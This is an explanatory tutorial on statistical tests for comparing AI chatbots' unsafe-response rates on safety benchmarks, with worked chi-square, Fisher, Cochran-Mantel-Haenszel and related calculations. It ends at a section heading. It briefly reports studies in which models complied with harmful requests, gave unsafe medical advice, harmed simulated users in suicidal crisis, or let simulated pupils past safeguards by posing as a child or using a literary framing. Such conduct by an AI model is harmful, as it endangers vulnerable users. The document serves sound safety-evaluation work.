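# Statistical tests for comparing unsafe-response rates: chi-square, Mann-Whitney, simulated nulls and many comparisons

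## What does a test of unsafe-response rates compare?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure how often AI models or chatbot products give answers that could do harm. Some questions ask for help with a fraud or a weapon; others come from a user in a suicidal crisis. A judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the unsafe-response rate is the share of scored answers judged unsafe. Published rates vary widely. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) put 500 child-safety questions to seven leading models and found rates from 2% to 58%.

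A statistical test calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap in unsafe-response rates at least as large as the one observed. A gap between 58% and 2% on 500 questions is clear without a test. Most gaps are smaller or rest on fewer questions, so the two percentages alone don't show whether the models differ or one of them had an unlucky draw. The calculation is usually easy. Analysts more often make mistakes earlier, when they decide what to compare and what to count as one observation.

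### From answers to rates

Researchers record the scores in a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per question. In the invented example below, 1 means an unsafe answer and 0 means a safe one. Questions 1 to 3 are about self-harm, and questions 4 to 6 are about fraud.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
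| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 = 17% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/6 = 50% |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* provides a real matrix of this form, with six older models, 938 questions and no empty cells. The rates run from 0.3% for Llama-2-7B-chat to 9.1% for ChatGLM2, or roughly 3 and 85 unsafe answers (own arithmetic). The lab's listing ranks models by mean score, so ChatGLM2, the least safe of the six, ranks first. Higher scores mean safer models in other benchmarks, such as *HELM Safety*, where Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. It is therefore useful to check the direction of the scores before running any test.

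The 0s and 1s above are binary scores, but many judges first give a severity grade, commonly from 1 to 5. These grades are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 1 to 2. Evaluators often then split the grades into two classes. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, counted grades 1 and 2 as safe and grades 3 to 5 as unsafe, so a borderline 3 and a flagrant 5 count the same. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues also split a five-point scale in two, because they wanted to measure how often a model engages with a risky request rather than how bad its worst answers are.

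A rate can serve as a score. Model C's rate is 50% overall but 100% on self-harm and 0% on fraud, and an analyst interested in categories would use the two category rates. Wei and colleagues calculated a rate for each chatbot character they tested, using 50 questions per character. Grades and rates are both bounded scores, meaning they stay within a fixed range.

The choice of score can greatly change how unsafe a chatbot looks. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations between simulated users in suicidal crisis and deployed chatbots, and used a judge model to flag harmful behaviour. GPT-5.5 was flagged at least once in 48.3% of its conversations, a high rate, but it averaged 2.1 flags per conversation, compared with 15.1 for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika.

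### Models, categories and subgroups

Comparisons between models usually use the same questions for each model. Kaiyom and colleagues ran 24 models on the same five benchmarks, and every row in the invented matrix covers the same six columns. An analyst can therefore make a paired comparison, comparing two models question by question.

Comparisons between categories never allow this, because the fraud and self-harm categories contain different questions. In the matrix, 6 of the 9 self-harm answers are unsafe, compared with 3 of the 9 fraud answers. If question 2 had been worded so that all three models answered it safely, both categories would have 3 unsafe answers out of 9. The same doubt applies to real category tables. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports that its reference model gave 3.0% unsafe answers on sex-related crime and 0.3% on indiscriminate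 weapons. The model may handle sex-related crime worse, or the questions on that topic may be more provocative.

Subgroups, meaning subsets defined by something other than harm category, can be compared on the same questions or on different ones. For example, an evaluator can attribute the same question to a teenager and a pensioner, or write separate questions for each. Wei and colleagues combined the two approaches. On each of 16 platforms, they divided 5,000 questions among the 100 most popular characters, 50 each, and then divided the same 5,000 among 100 randomly chosen characters. The popular and random sets therefore answered the same questions, but the characters within each set answered different ones.

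### p-values, intervals and errors

Models A and B have unsafe-response rates of 83% and 17%. The null hypothesis is that the compared groups do not differ, which here means that A and B are equally likely to answer any given question unsafely. Both models answered question 2 unsafely and question 3 safely, so those questions don't show which model is worse. The other four questions (1, 4, 5 and 6) are discordant, meaning that one model answered safely and the other unsafely. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant question was as likely to go against A as against B, like a coin toss. Four tosses have 16 equally likely outcomes, and in two of them all four land the same way. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. All four discordant questions went the same way, so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

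A result is conventionally called significant when p is below 0.05, so this one isn't, even though A's rate is five times B's. The p-value of 0.125 is how often two equally safe models would produce a split at least this lopsided, not the probability that the two models are equally safe.

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty in a measured rate, in the same units as the rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula. For a rate p measured on n questions, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is √(p(1−p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. For model C, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/6), or about 20 percentage points, so the interval runs from 10% to 90%. With 600 questions at the same rate, it would run from 46% to 54%. If someone repeatedly drew new question sets and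 computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The formula assumes a large number of questions, so it is rough with only six. For model A, it gives an upper limit of 113%.

A type I error is a false alarm, in which the analyst declares a difference between models that do not differ. The 0.05 threshold is meant to limit such errors to 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true. A type II error is a failure to detect a real difference, which is very likely with only six questions. Five discordant questions that all go against one model yield a p-value of 2/32, or 0.063, so the result can be significant only if all six go against the same model. Suppose that A answers each question unsafely with probability 5/6, and B with probability 1/6. The chance that all six go against A is then (25/36)⁶, or about 11%, so the test would miss this large difference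 nearly nine times in ten.

Pairing affects how precisely an analyst can measure a gap. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares it to exams, where a 10-point lead means more if both candidates took the same exam, because neither can have had easier questions. The rates for models B and C differ by 33 points. If the analyst ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions, the standard error of that gap is 28 points. But B's only failure in the matrix is on a question that C also failed, and the standard error of the question-by-question differences is 21 points. If B's failure moved from question 2 to question 5, both rates would stay the same, but the paired standard error would rise to 33 points. Pairing therefore improves precision more when models tend to fail the same questions. Miller expects that they usually will, even when the models are unrelated.

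### Two sources of chance

So far, "luck" has meant both which questions happened to be included in the test and which answers the model happened to give. Most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Wang calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise and the variation from the model's answers prediction noise.

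Miller writes the score on question i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. The term xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over endless repetitions, and εᵢ is the accident of the single answer recorded. If model C answers question 3 unsafely 60% of the time, then x is 0.6, and the recorded 1 includes an accident of 0.4. Over n independently drawn questions the variance of the measured rate, which is the square of its standard error, comes to

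(Var(x) + average Var(ε)) / n.

Asking every question K times and averaging the answers divides the second term by K and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's worked example, failure rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and the average Var(ε) 1/6. Repeating each question indefinitely would then remove two-thirds of the variance, and only more questions could reduce the rest.

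Getting the same scores when rerunning a benchmark therefore doesn't show that the models would rank the same way on new questions. Wang imagines two models, each of which gives the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions on every run, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun would reproduce the gap of two, but the number right would vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another, so a new set could easily reverse the order.

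Some evaluators turn the randomness off. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports results at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, for every model except one that had no temperature setting. Miller advises against doing this only to reduce noise. A model that would give the unsafe answer 60% of the time may then give it every time, and in one of his examples the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

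Whether prediction noise or data noise is larger depends on the benchmark. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger in paired comparisons, but the examples are mostly coding and mathematics tests. A model that refuses the same dangerous request every time has almost no prediction noise, so data noise may well be larger on a safety benchmark.

### How far a claim can reach

The unit of analysis is what counts as one independent observation, such as an answer, a question, a persona or a whole product. A test supports conclusions only about the population those units came from.

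In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), three models each answered eight prompts 240 times and two prompts 270 times, which makes 2,460 answers per model. The answers to a single prompt are independent draws, and a test on them shows whether the models differ on that prompt. On a prompt about a payroll deduction, two of the models had unsafe-response rates of 4.1% and 70.7%. For the ten prompts together, the analysis takes the difference in rates on each prompt and tests those ten numbers, rather than treating the answers as 2,460 separate observations.

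Three claims that look alike in a summary need different units. The narrowest is that model A did worse than model B on these questions. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on a fixed question set "benchmark accuracy". The only noise that matters for it is prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers when the same question is repeated. If each model in the matrix always gives the same answer to a given question, A did worse by five failures to one, and no statistical test is needed.

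A wider claim is that A does worse on questions like these. NIST calls accuracy in this wider sense "generalized accuracy". Its intervals are wider because they allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces psychologists' awareness of this problem to Clark, who in 1973 described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers tested a handful of words or sentences and then announced findings about language in general. One solution is a statistical model that treats each question as a random draw with its own difficulty. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues build one for AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026).

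A lot still depends on what "like these" means, because nobody draws safety questions at random from a list of all possible ones. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues generated theirs with language models, filtered out near-duplicates and had specialists review the clinical and grooming questions. At best, the population is all the questions that procedure could have produced.

The broadest claim is that character platforms as a type give unsafe responses more often than general-purpose models. A test of that claim should count each product as one observation. Wei and colleagues compared 16 character platforms with 10 general-purpose models, using one overall unsafe-response rate for each, and found averages of 65.1% and 17.7%. They chose popular platforms instead of sampling at random, but 16 products are a fair basis for some conclusions about the type.

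Liao and colleagues have a weaker basis for comparing companion apps with general models. Their 960 conversations cover eight configurations, four of them companion apps, but three of those four are Character.AI characters running the same default model, so the comparison is between two companion products and four general ones. They report p-values below 0.001 for companion apps against general models, but their tests count conversations, so the results are evidence only that these particular products differ. If the tests counted products instead, there would be only 15 ways to pick which two of the six are the companion apps. Even if both had scored worse than all four others, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in 15, or 6.7% (own arithmetic). The comparison also depends heavily on one general product. Without Grok 4.3, which averaged 12.0 flags per conversation, the general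 models' average falls from 5.0 to about 2.7 (own arithmetic).

None of this shows that a system is safe. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, distinguishes between generalizing to more questions of the same kind and generalizing to the property that the questions should measure. Narrower intervals help only with the first kind of generalization.

Once the analyst has chosen the unit, the choice of test depends mainly on the type of score and on whether the groups were given the same questions. *Think Before You Code* (2026) compares ways of prompting models on the same coding tasks. It uses McNemar's test for its binary scores and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for its other per-item scores. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps* also has one binary outcome per prompt for each model, but it uses a chi-square test, which does not account for the models being given the same prompts.

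| Score | Groups | Separate questions or units | Same questions, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Two | Chi-square test or Fisher's exact test | McNemar's test |
| Binary | Three or more | Chi-square test | Cochran's Q test |
| Severity grade or rate | Two | Mann-Whitney test | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Severity grade or rate | Three or more | Kruskal-Wallis test | Friedman test |
| Any score in a non-standard design | Any number | Simulated null distribution | Simulated null distribution |

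## When does a chi-square test fit, and what does it test?

A chi-square test suits binary scores from groups that answered separate questions. It compares the number of unsafe answers in each group with the number expected if all groups had the same unsafe-response rate.

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) published the counts needed to work through a chi-square test in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. They assembled HealthAdvice, a set of 222 questions like those patients type into search engines, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. Two of the researchers typed each question into the public web pages of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They collected almost all the answers between September and December 2024, so the results describe models that are now about two years old. Meta changed its model partway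 through, and 15 of Llama's 222 answers came from Llama 3.0.

Fifteen physicians labelled the answers acceptable or problematic without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The same physician judged all four answers to a question, in random order, so a strict physician was strict with every chatbot. "Problematic" meant worse than a board-certified physician would have written. This is broader than "unsafe", because an answer could be problematic if it was badly written or left out an essential question about the patient's history. The calculations below use problematic answers in place of unsafe ones.

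### Pearson's statistic, cell by cell

Claude gave 48 problematic answers, Gemini 61, GPT-4o 70 and Llama 96, for a total of 275 out of 888, or 31.0%. The null hypothesis is that all four chatbots have the same rate, and the best estimate of that rate is the overall 31.0%. At that rate, the expected counts for each chatbot are 68.75 problematic answers and 153.25 acceptable ones. In general, the expected count for a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the total number of answers.

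Pearson's statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed counts (O) and expected counts (E), each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

For Claude's problematic answers, the gap between the observed and expected counts is 48 − 68.75 = −20.75. Its square is 430.56, and dividing that by the expected count of 68.75 gives 6.26. The table shows the same calculation for all eight cells. The arithmetic is this report's own, with sums taken before rounding.

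| | Problematic | Contribution to χ² | Acceptable | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48 | 6.26 | 174 | 2.81 |
| Gemini | 61 | 0.87 | 161 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 0.02 | 152 | 0.01 |
| Llama | 96 | 10.80 | 126 | 4.85 |
| Total | 275 | 17.96 | 613 | 8.06 |

The two contribution columns add up to 26.017, the value that Draelos and colleagues published.

The p-value depends on the statistic and the degrees of freedom, which are the number of cells that can vary freely once the row and column totals are fixed. Here, three of the problematic counts determine the fourth and all the acceptable counts, so there are 3 degrees of freedom. A table with r rows and c columns has (r − 1)(c − 1). If the null hypothesis is true, χ² averages about the same as its degrees of freedom. With 3 degrees of freedom, it then exceeds 7.8 5% of the time and reaches 26.017 about once in 100,000 times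 (own arithmetic).

The same value of χ² can therefore mean different things in different tables. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* reports a χ² of 151.65 with 15 degrees of freedom for one comparison of medical models, which is far larger than chance would be likely to produce. For another comparison, between six models, it reports 4.90 with 5 degrees of freedom. This is close to 5, the average value when models do not differ, and the p-value is 0.43.

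*Decisions of Greek Courts Securing the Right of Parent–Child Communication*, a study of family-court rulings, lists the usual conditions for a reliable p-value. The cells must hold counts rather than percentages, each case must appear in exactly one cell, and the groups must be independent. Expected counts should be at least 5 in at least 80% of the cells and never below 1. HealthAdvice's smallest expected count is 68.75, well above these minimums, but its groups are not independent because all four chatbots answered the same questions.

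Answers can also resemble one another because they come from the same model. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) used chi-square and Fisher's exact tests on categorical results, then repeated its main comparison with a regression that accounts for clustering by model.

### How large is the difference, and where is it?

A small p-value can come from a large difference or from a large number of answers. If each chatbot had answered ten times as many questions and failed at the same rates, χ² would have been 260 instead of 26. *The chi-square test of independence* therefore advises following a significant result with a measure of strength, most commonly Cramér's V:

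V = √(χ² / (N × k)),

where N is the number of answers and k is either the number of rows minus 1 or the number of columns minus 1, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0, for no association, to 1, for a perfect one. For HealthAdvice it is √(26.017/888), or 0.17 (own arithmetic).

*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) compares three models on a binary score, with 300 answers for each of three short scenarios about vulnerable users, and finds values of V from 0.84 to 1.00. A V of 1.00, the maximum, means that knowing which model wrote an answer is enough to know its score.

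Verbal labels for V are less useful because they vary between papers. *Use of Probiotics with Antibiotics*, a survey of pharmacy practice, sets the thresholds for small, medium and large effects at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, each divided by √k. HealthAdvice has k = 1, so its V of 0.17 counts as small. *Machine learning-driven identification of virulence determinants in Borrelia burgdorferi*, a study of the bacterium that causes Lyme disease, calls anything above 0.25 strong, so a V of 0.27 with k = 1 would be strong there but small by the survey's thresholds.

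The label "small" also fits HealthAdvice poorly, because the worst chatbot had twice the problematic-answer rate of the best. A difference in rates is easier to interpret. In HealthAdvice, the difference between Llama and Claude is 21.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 30 if the analyst ignores that the chatbots answered the same questions (own arithmetic). *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) reports such differences, with 95% intervals, alongside its chi-square tests.

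A chi-square test on four chatbots doesn't show which of them differ. Standardised residuals help to locate the difference. Each one is the gap O − E divided by the standard error that the gap would have under the null hypothesis:

(O − E) / √(E × (1 − row total/N) × (1 − column total/N)).

Residuals beyond 2 in either direction are unusual under the null hypothesis, and the *Borrelia* study uses that cutoff to pick out individual protein variants. For problematic answers in HealthAdvice, the residuals are −3.5 for Claude, −1.3 for Gemini, 0.2 for GPT-4o and 4.6 for Llama (own arithmetic). Claude did better than the average of the four models, Llama did worse, and Gemini and GPT-4o were close to it.

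A residual compares one chatbot with the whole group. To compare chatbots with each other, Draelos and colleagues ran a z-test on each of the six pairs. The square of this z equals the χ² of the corresponding 2×2 table, so the two tests give the same p-value. After correction for six comparisons, Llama differed significantly from Claude (p = 0.000007) and from Gemini (p = 0.003). The difference between Llama and GPT-4o just missed significance (p = 0.065), and no remaining pair had a lower p-value. The study therefore did not establish that Claude was better than Gemini or GPT-4o at avoiding problematic answers.

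The physicians also attached more specific labels, including "unsafe" for advice that could harm a patient who followed it. Claude had the lowest unsafe rate (5.0%) and GPT-4o the highest (13.5%), just above Llama (13.1%). The chatbots differed significantly on this label too (χ² = 13.189, p = 0.0042). They did not differ significantly in how often they left out important information or failed to ask about history. The overall ranking does not hold for every kind of fault, and GPT-4o looks worse on the label closest to physical harm than it does overall.

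### Goodness of fit is a different test

The calculation above is a chi-square test of independence. It uses the counts of both problematic and acceptable answers to test whether an answer's label is independent of the chatbot that gave it. The chi-square goodness-of-fit test instead compares a single list of counts with a list of expected counts. An analyst might use it to check whether unsafe answers fall across harm categories in the expected proportions.

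The goodness-of-fit and independence tests are easy to confuse in software. SciPy, a widely used Python library, has a separate function for each. If an analyst enters only the four problematic counts (48, 61, 70 and 96), the goodness-of-fit function returns 17.96. The independence function returns 0 because, according to SciPy's documentation, the expected counts for a one-dimensional table always equal the observed ones. The analyst has to enter the acceptable counts as well to get 26.02.

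The goodness-of-fit function also has a risky default. Unless the analyst supplies expected counts, SciPy uses the same expected count for every group. This works for HealthAdvice, where every chatbot answered 222 questions, but harm categories usually differ in size. If a benchmark has 20 unsafe answers to 200 fraud questions and 5 unsafe answers to 50 self-harm questions, the rate is 10% in both categories. A uniform split expects 12.5 unsafe answers in each, which gives a χ² of 9.0 and a p-value of 0.003 for a difference that doesn't exist. Expected counts in proportion to the number of questions are 20 and 5, which give a χ² of 0.

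*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* gives results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, for three versions of the model Mistral-Large. The version labelled "Helpful" complied with 105 of the 300 requests, which are split into six categories of 22 to 67 requests each. The counts in the table below are calculated from the published percentages (own arithmetic).

| Category | Requests | Complied | Expected, uniform split | Expected, by number of requests |
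|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical/biological | 56 | 15 | 17.5 | 19.6 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 29 | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Harassment/bullying | 25 | 1 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| Harmful (miscellaneous) | 22 | 5 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Illegal | 65 | 8 | 17.5 | 22.8 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 47 | 17.5 | 22.8 |

The miscellaneous category contains only 22 requests and had 5 compliant answers, compared with 7.7 expected at the overall rate. A uniform split raises the expected count to 17.5, which makes the category seem remarkably safe. It also nearly doubles the goodness-of-fit statistic, from 45.6 to 87.3 (own arithmetic).

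For a category with n questions, the expected count of unsafe answers is n times the overall unsafe-response rate. The expected counts must add up to the total number of unsafe answers, not the number of questions. SciPy raises an error if the observed and expected totals disagree.

### The goodness-of-fit test loses power as rates rise

Even with correct expected counts, the goodness-of-fit statistic is smaller than the independence statistic, by an exact factor. Let r be the overall unsafe-response rate, n the number of questions in a group, and d the gap between the group's observed and expected unsafe answers. If a group has d more unsafe answers than expected, it has d fewer safe ones, so the squared gap is the same in both cells. The unsafe cell contributes d²/(rn) and the safe cell contributes d²/((1 − r)n). Together they make d²/(r(1 − r)n), of which the unsafe cell's share is 1 −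 r. This holds for every group, whatever its size, so

goodness of fit on unsafe counts = independence statistic × (1 − r).

In HealthAdvice, r is 0.310, so the statistic falls from 26.02 to 26.02 × (1 − 0.310) = 17.96, and the p-value rises from about 0.00001 to 0.00045. This makes no practical difference here, but it could in a closer case. At this overall rate, a goodness-of-fit test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so only about 1% of the time, so it misses more real differences. All of these calculations are this report's own.

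The loss arises because no chatbot can have more than 222 problematic answers, but the goodness-of-fit test allows any split of the 275 among the chatbots. The counts therefore vary less by chance than the test assumes, so real differences look less surprising than they should.

When failures are rare, a goodness-of-fit test on the unsafe counts alone gives nearly the same statistic as the full chi-square test, which also includes the safe responses. The published χ² of 13.189 for the "unsafe" label is consistent with counts of 11 for Claude, 17 for Gemini, 30 for GPT-4o and 29 for Llama, an overall rate of 9.8%. The goodness-of-fit statistic for these counts is 11.90, about 90% of the full value (own arithmetic). At the average rate of 65.1% that Wei and colleagues found on character platforms, it would be only 35% of the full value.

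The goodness-of-fit result also depends on which label the analyst counts. Testing the acceptable answers in HealthAdvice instead of the problematic ones gives a statistic of 8.06 and a p-value of 0.045 (own arithmetic), which is a hundred times larger than the p-value for the problematic answers. The independence test gives 26.02 either way, and it is the better choice whenever the number of safe answers is known. Goodness of fit is useful when that number is unknown, for example when a company has a list of harmful incidents by product and knows only each product's share of the traffic.

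### Percentages are not counts

The chi-square test needs counts, but published tables often give only percentages. Entering percentages as counts treats every group as if it had answered 100 questions, which multiplies χ² by 100/n when each group answered n. Suppose two chatbots answer 50 questions each and give 10 and 18 unsafe answers, or 20% and 36%. The correct χ² is 3.17, with a p-value of 0.075. Entering 20 and 36 out of 100 doubles χ² to 6.35 and lowers the p-value to 0.012, so a non-significant result becomes significant. With more than 100 questions per group, χ² comes out too small. For HealthAdvice, it would fall from 26.0 to 11.7 (own arithmetic).

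Anyone who reuses a published chi-square result should therefore check what went into it. In *Mitigating Trojanized Prompt Chains in Educational LLM Use Cases*, Charles, Curry and Charles (2025) ran 500 trials in which simulated pupils tried to get unsafe content from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, either by posing as a confused child or by presenting the request as a literary exercise. Their results table gives the number of trials and the percentage that got past the safeguards. They report a χ² of 0.450 with 3 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.930, but do not print the table of counts behind it.

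Multiplying the percentages by the numbers of trials recovers the counts. GPT-3.5 had 23 successes in 128 literary trials and 25 in 130 child trials, and GPT-4 had 24 in 119 and 21 in 123. A test of independence on the four groups gives a chi-square statistic of exactly 0.450, while percentages would have given 0.37 (own arithmetic). The authors therefore used counts, and the calculation is sound.

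The choice of trials is a bigger weakness in this result than the arithmetic. Of the 500 trials, 196 used low-risk prompts, which never got past either model's safeguards. These trials could not reveal a difference, but they pulled all four rates towards zero. In the 154 high-risk trials, the four success rates ranged from 35% to 63%, which gives a χ² of 6.21 and a p-value of 0.10 (own arithmetic). That still isn't significant, but it is far below 0.93. Charles and colleagues note that GPT-4's higher rates on high-risk prompts may matter in practice.

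### Tables with small counts

The chi-square curve is an approximation that works well when expected counts are large. Under the usual rule, which *Use of Probiotics with Antibiotics* follows, the approximation is acceptable if no expected count is below 1 and no more than 20% are below 5. In a table with two rows and two columns, one cell is 25% of the total, so all four expected counts must reach 5. An observed count of zero is acceptable if the expected counts meet the rule. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* used chi-square tests throughout, and every expected count exceeded 5. On a benchmark with a 2% unsafe-response rate, each group would need 250 questions to reach an expected count of 5 unsafe responses.

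Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation for two groups. It keeps the row and column totals fixed and calculates the probability of every possible table with those totals. Consider the miscellaneous HarmBench category again. The "Helpful" version of Mistral-Large complied with 5 of 22 requests, and another version, labelled "VA", complied with none of 22. The expected count is 2.5 compliant answers for each version, which is too small for chi-square. If the five compliant answers had fallen at random among the 44, the probability that all five came from the "Helpful" version would be

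22/44 × 21/43 × 20/42 × 19/41 × 18/40 = 0.024.

An equally extreme result in the other direction has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is 0.048, as *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* reports. An ordinary chi-square test would have given 0.018 (own arithmetic), which is too small. Chi-square p-values are usually too small when expected counts are small, according to MedCalc's *chi squared test*, a handbook page from a maker of statistical software.

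A common adjustment, Yates's correction, moves each observed count half a unit closer to its expected count before the difference is squared. In this example it gives a p-value of 0.057 (own arithmetic). The three methods give p-values on both sides of 0.05, so the analyst should choose one before seeing the results. SciPy's independence function applies Yates's correction to two-by-two tables by default, so its p-value can differ from one calculated by hand without it.

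Zero counts also cause trouble for the odds ratio, which analysts often report with Fisher's test. The odds of an unsafe answer are the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of safe ones, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. If a group has no safe answers, the calculation divides by zero. *Adaptive Capitulation* avoids this by adding 0.5 to every cell. For one comparison of GPT and Grok, it reports an odds ratio of 5.10 with a p-value of 0.497. The figures fit counts of 100 out of 100 and 98 out of 100 (own arithmetic), so a difference of two answers would be enough to produce the fivefold odds ratio.

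For tables with more than two rows or columns, the number of possible tables can become too large to list, so analysts often simulate a sample of them. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people grade 1,250 chatbot answers on four levels of harm severity and three levels of relevance to the prompt. They asked whether relevance varied with severity. Only 7 answers had the highest severity and 29 the lowest relevance, so the expected count of answers with both is 7 × 29/1,250, or 0.16. Five of the 12 expected counts are below 5, and three are below 1 (own arithmetic).

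When cells are this small, a single answer can change χ² sharply. None of the 1,250 answers fell into the rarest cell, but one would have contributed 4.3 to χ², and two 20.8 (own arithmetic). The smooth chi-square curve doesn't account for such jumps.

Hu and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels at random 50,000 times, keeping the row and column totals fixed, and recalculated χ² after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffled tables with a χ² at least as large as the real table's 50.17. It was 0.0003, or about 15 shuffles in 50,000. The ordinary chi-square curve, with 6 degrees of freedom, would have given about 0.000000004 (own arithmetic). Both values are significant, but they differ by a factor of roughly 70,000, and a gap like that could easily change whether a weaker result counts as significant.

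One cell contributes 43 of the chi-square statistic's 50.17 (own arithmetic). It contains the 14 answers that combined the second-highest severity with partial relevance, where 2.9 were expected. The association is weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.142. Shuffling removes the problem of small counts, but it still treats the answers as independent, unlike methods that resample whole questions.

### Groups with different mixes of categories

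Comparing overall rates is misleading if one group faced more of the difficult questions. This can happen when a platform blocks some questions before they reach the model, leaving no answer to score, or when an analyst combines results from different question sets. In the invented example below, each platform has 300 scored answers, but most of platform A's are about self-harm and most of platform B's are about fraud.

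| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 120 of 240 (50%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Fraud | 6 of 60 (10%) | 48 of 240 (20%) |
| Overall | 126 of 300 (42%) | 84 of 300 (28%) |

Platform A is safer in both categories, but its overall rate is worse because a larger share of its questions are about self-harm, which produce more unsafe answers on both platforms. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. An ordinary chi-square test on the overall counts gives a statistic of 12.9 (p = 0.0003), which supports the wrong conclusion that A is less safe.

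The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test compares the platforms within each category and then combines the results. *FlowPRO* (2026), a robotics paper that uses the test to pool success rates across eight combinations of task and starting model, sets out the formulas. For each category, the analyst takes platform A's observed number of unsafe answers (a), its expected number (E), and the variance (V) that a would have if the two platforms had the same rate in that category:

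E = (A's answers × unsafe answers) / N

V = (A's answers × B's answers × unsafe answers × safe answers) / (N² × (N − 1)),

where N is the number of answers in the category from both platforms. The test statistic is

(sum of (a − E))² / (sum of V),

and the analyst compares it with the chi-square curve for 1 degree of freedom. In the example, platform A would be expected to give 240 × 156/300 = 124.8 unsafe answers on self-harm and gave 120. On fraud, it would be expected to give 10.8 and gave 6. Both gaps are −4.8, so they add up to −9.6. The variances are 12.02 and 7.11. The statistic is 9.6²/19.13 = 4.82, with a p-value of 0.028, and this time the difference favours platform A. The combined odds ratio, which weights the categories by size, is 0.58, meaning that A has lower odds of an unsafe answer than B. The odds ratio from the overall counts is 1.86.

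*Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) explains that the null hypothesis is no difference in any of the strata, the subgroups within which the test compares rates. A significant result therefore points to a difference in at least one stratum, but not necessarily in all of them. The test's false-positive rate also stays fairly close to the intended level in small samples. *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect* (2026) simulated clinical trials with four strata and 100 or 200 patients. The intended false-positive rate was 2.5%, and the actual rates were between 2.3% and 2.6%, compared with up to 3.7% for an alternative test.

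Its main weakness is that differences in opposite directions cancel out. The data from Charles and colleagues give a small example. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers slightly more often than GPT-3.5 on high-risk prompts (47% against 45%) and less often on medium-risk prompts (12% against 17%). Stratifying by risk level gives a test statistic of only 0.06 (own arithmetic). The 196 low-risk trials don't affect this result because they produced no unsafe answers and so add nothing to either sum. It therefore helps to look at the rates in each category before combining them.

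## When does a Mann-Whitney test fit?

The Mann-Whitney test suits ordered scores, such as severity grades, or a set of unsafe-response rates with one rate per chatbot character or product. A chi-square test on safe and unsafe counts treats every unsafe answer alike. The Mann-Whitney test compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first group's member has the higher score. Both tests assume separate groups and independent observations.

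The Mann-Whitney test is also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test or the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test. According to Significance's *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path*, Wilcoxon published a version based on sums of ranks in 1945, and Mann and Whitney worked out the properties of the equivalent statistic U in 1947. It is different from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is for paired scores.

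### Counting pairs

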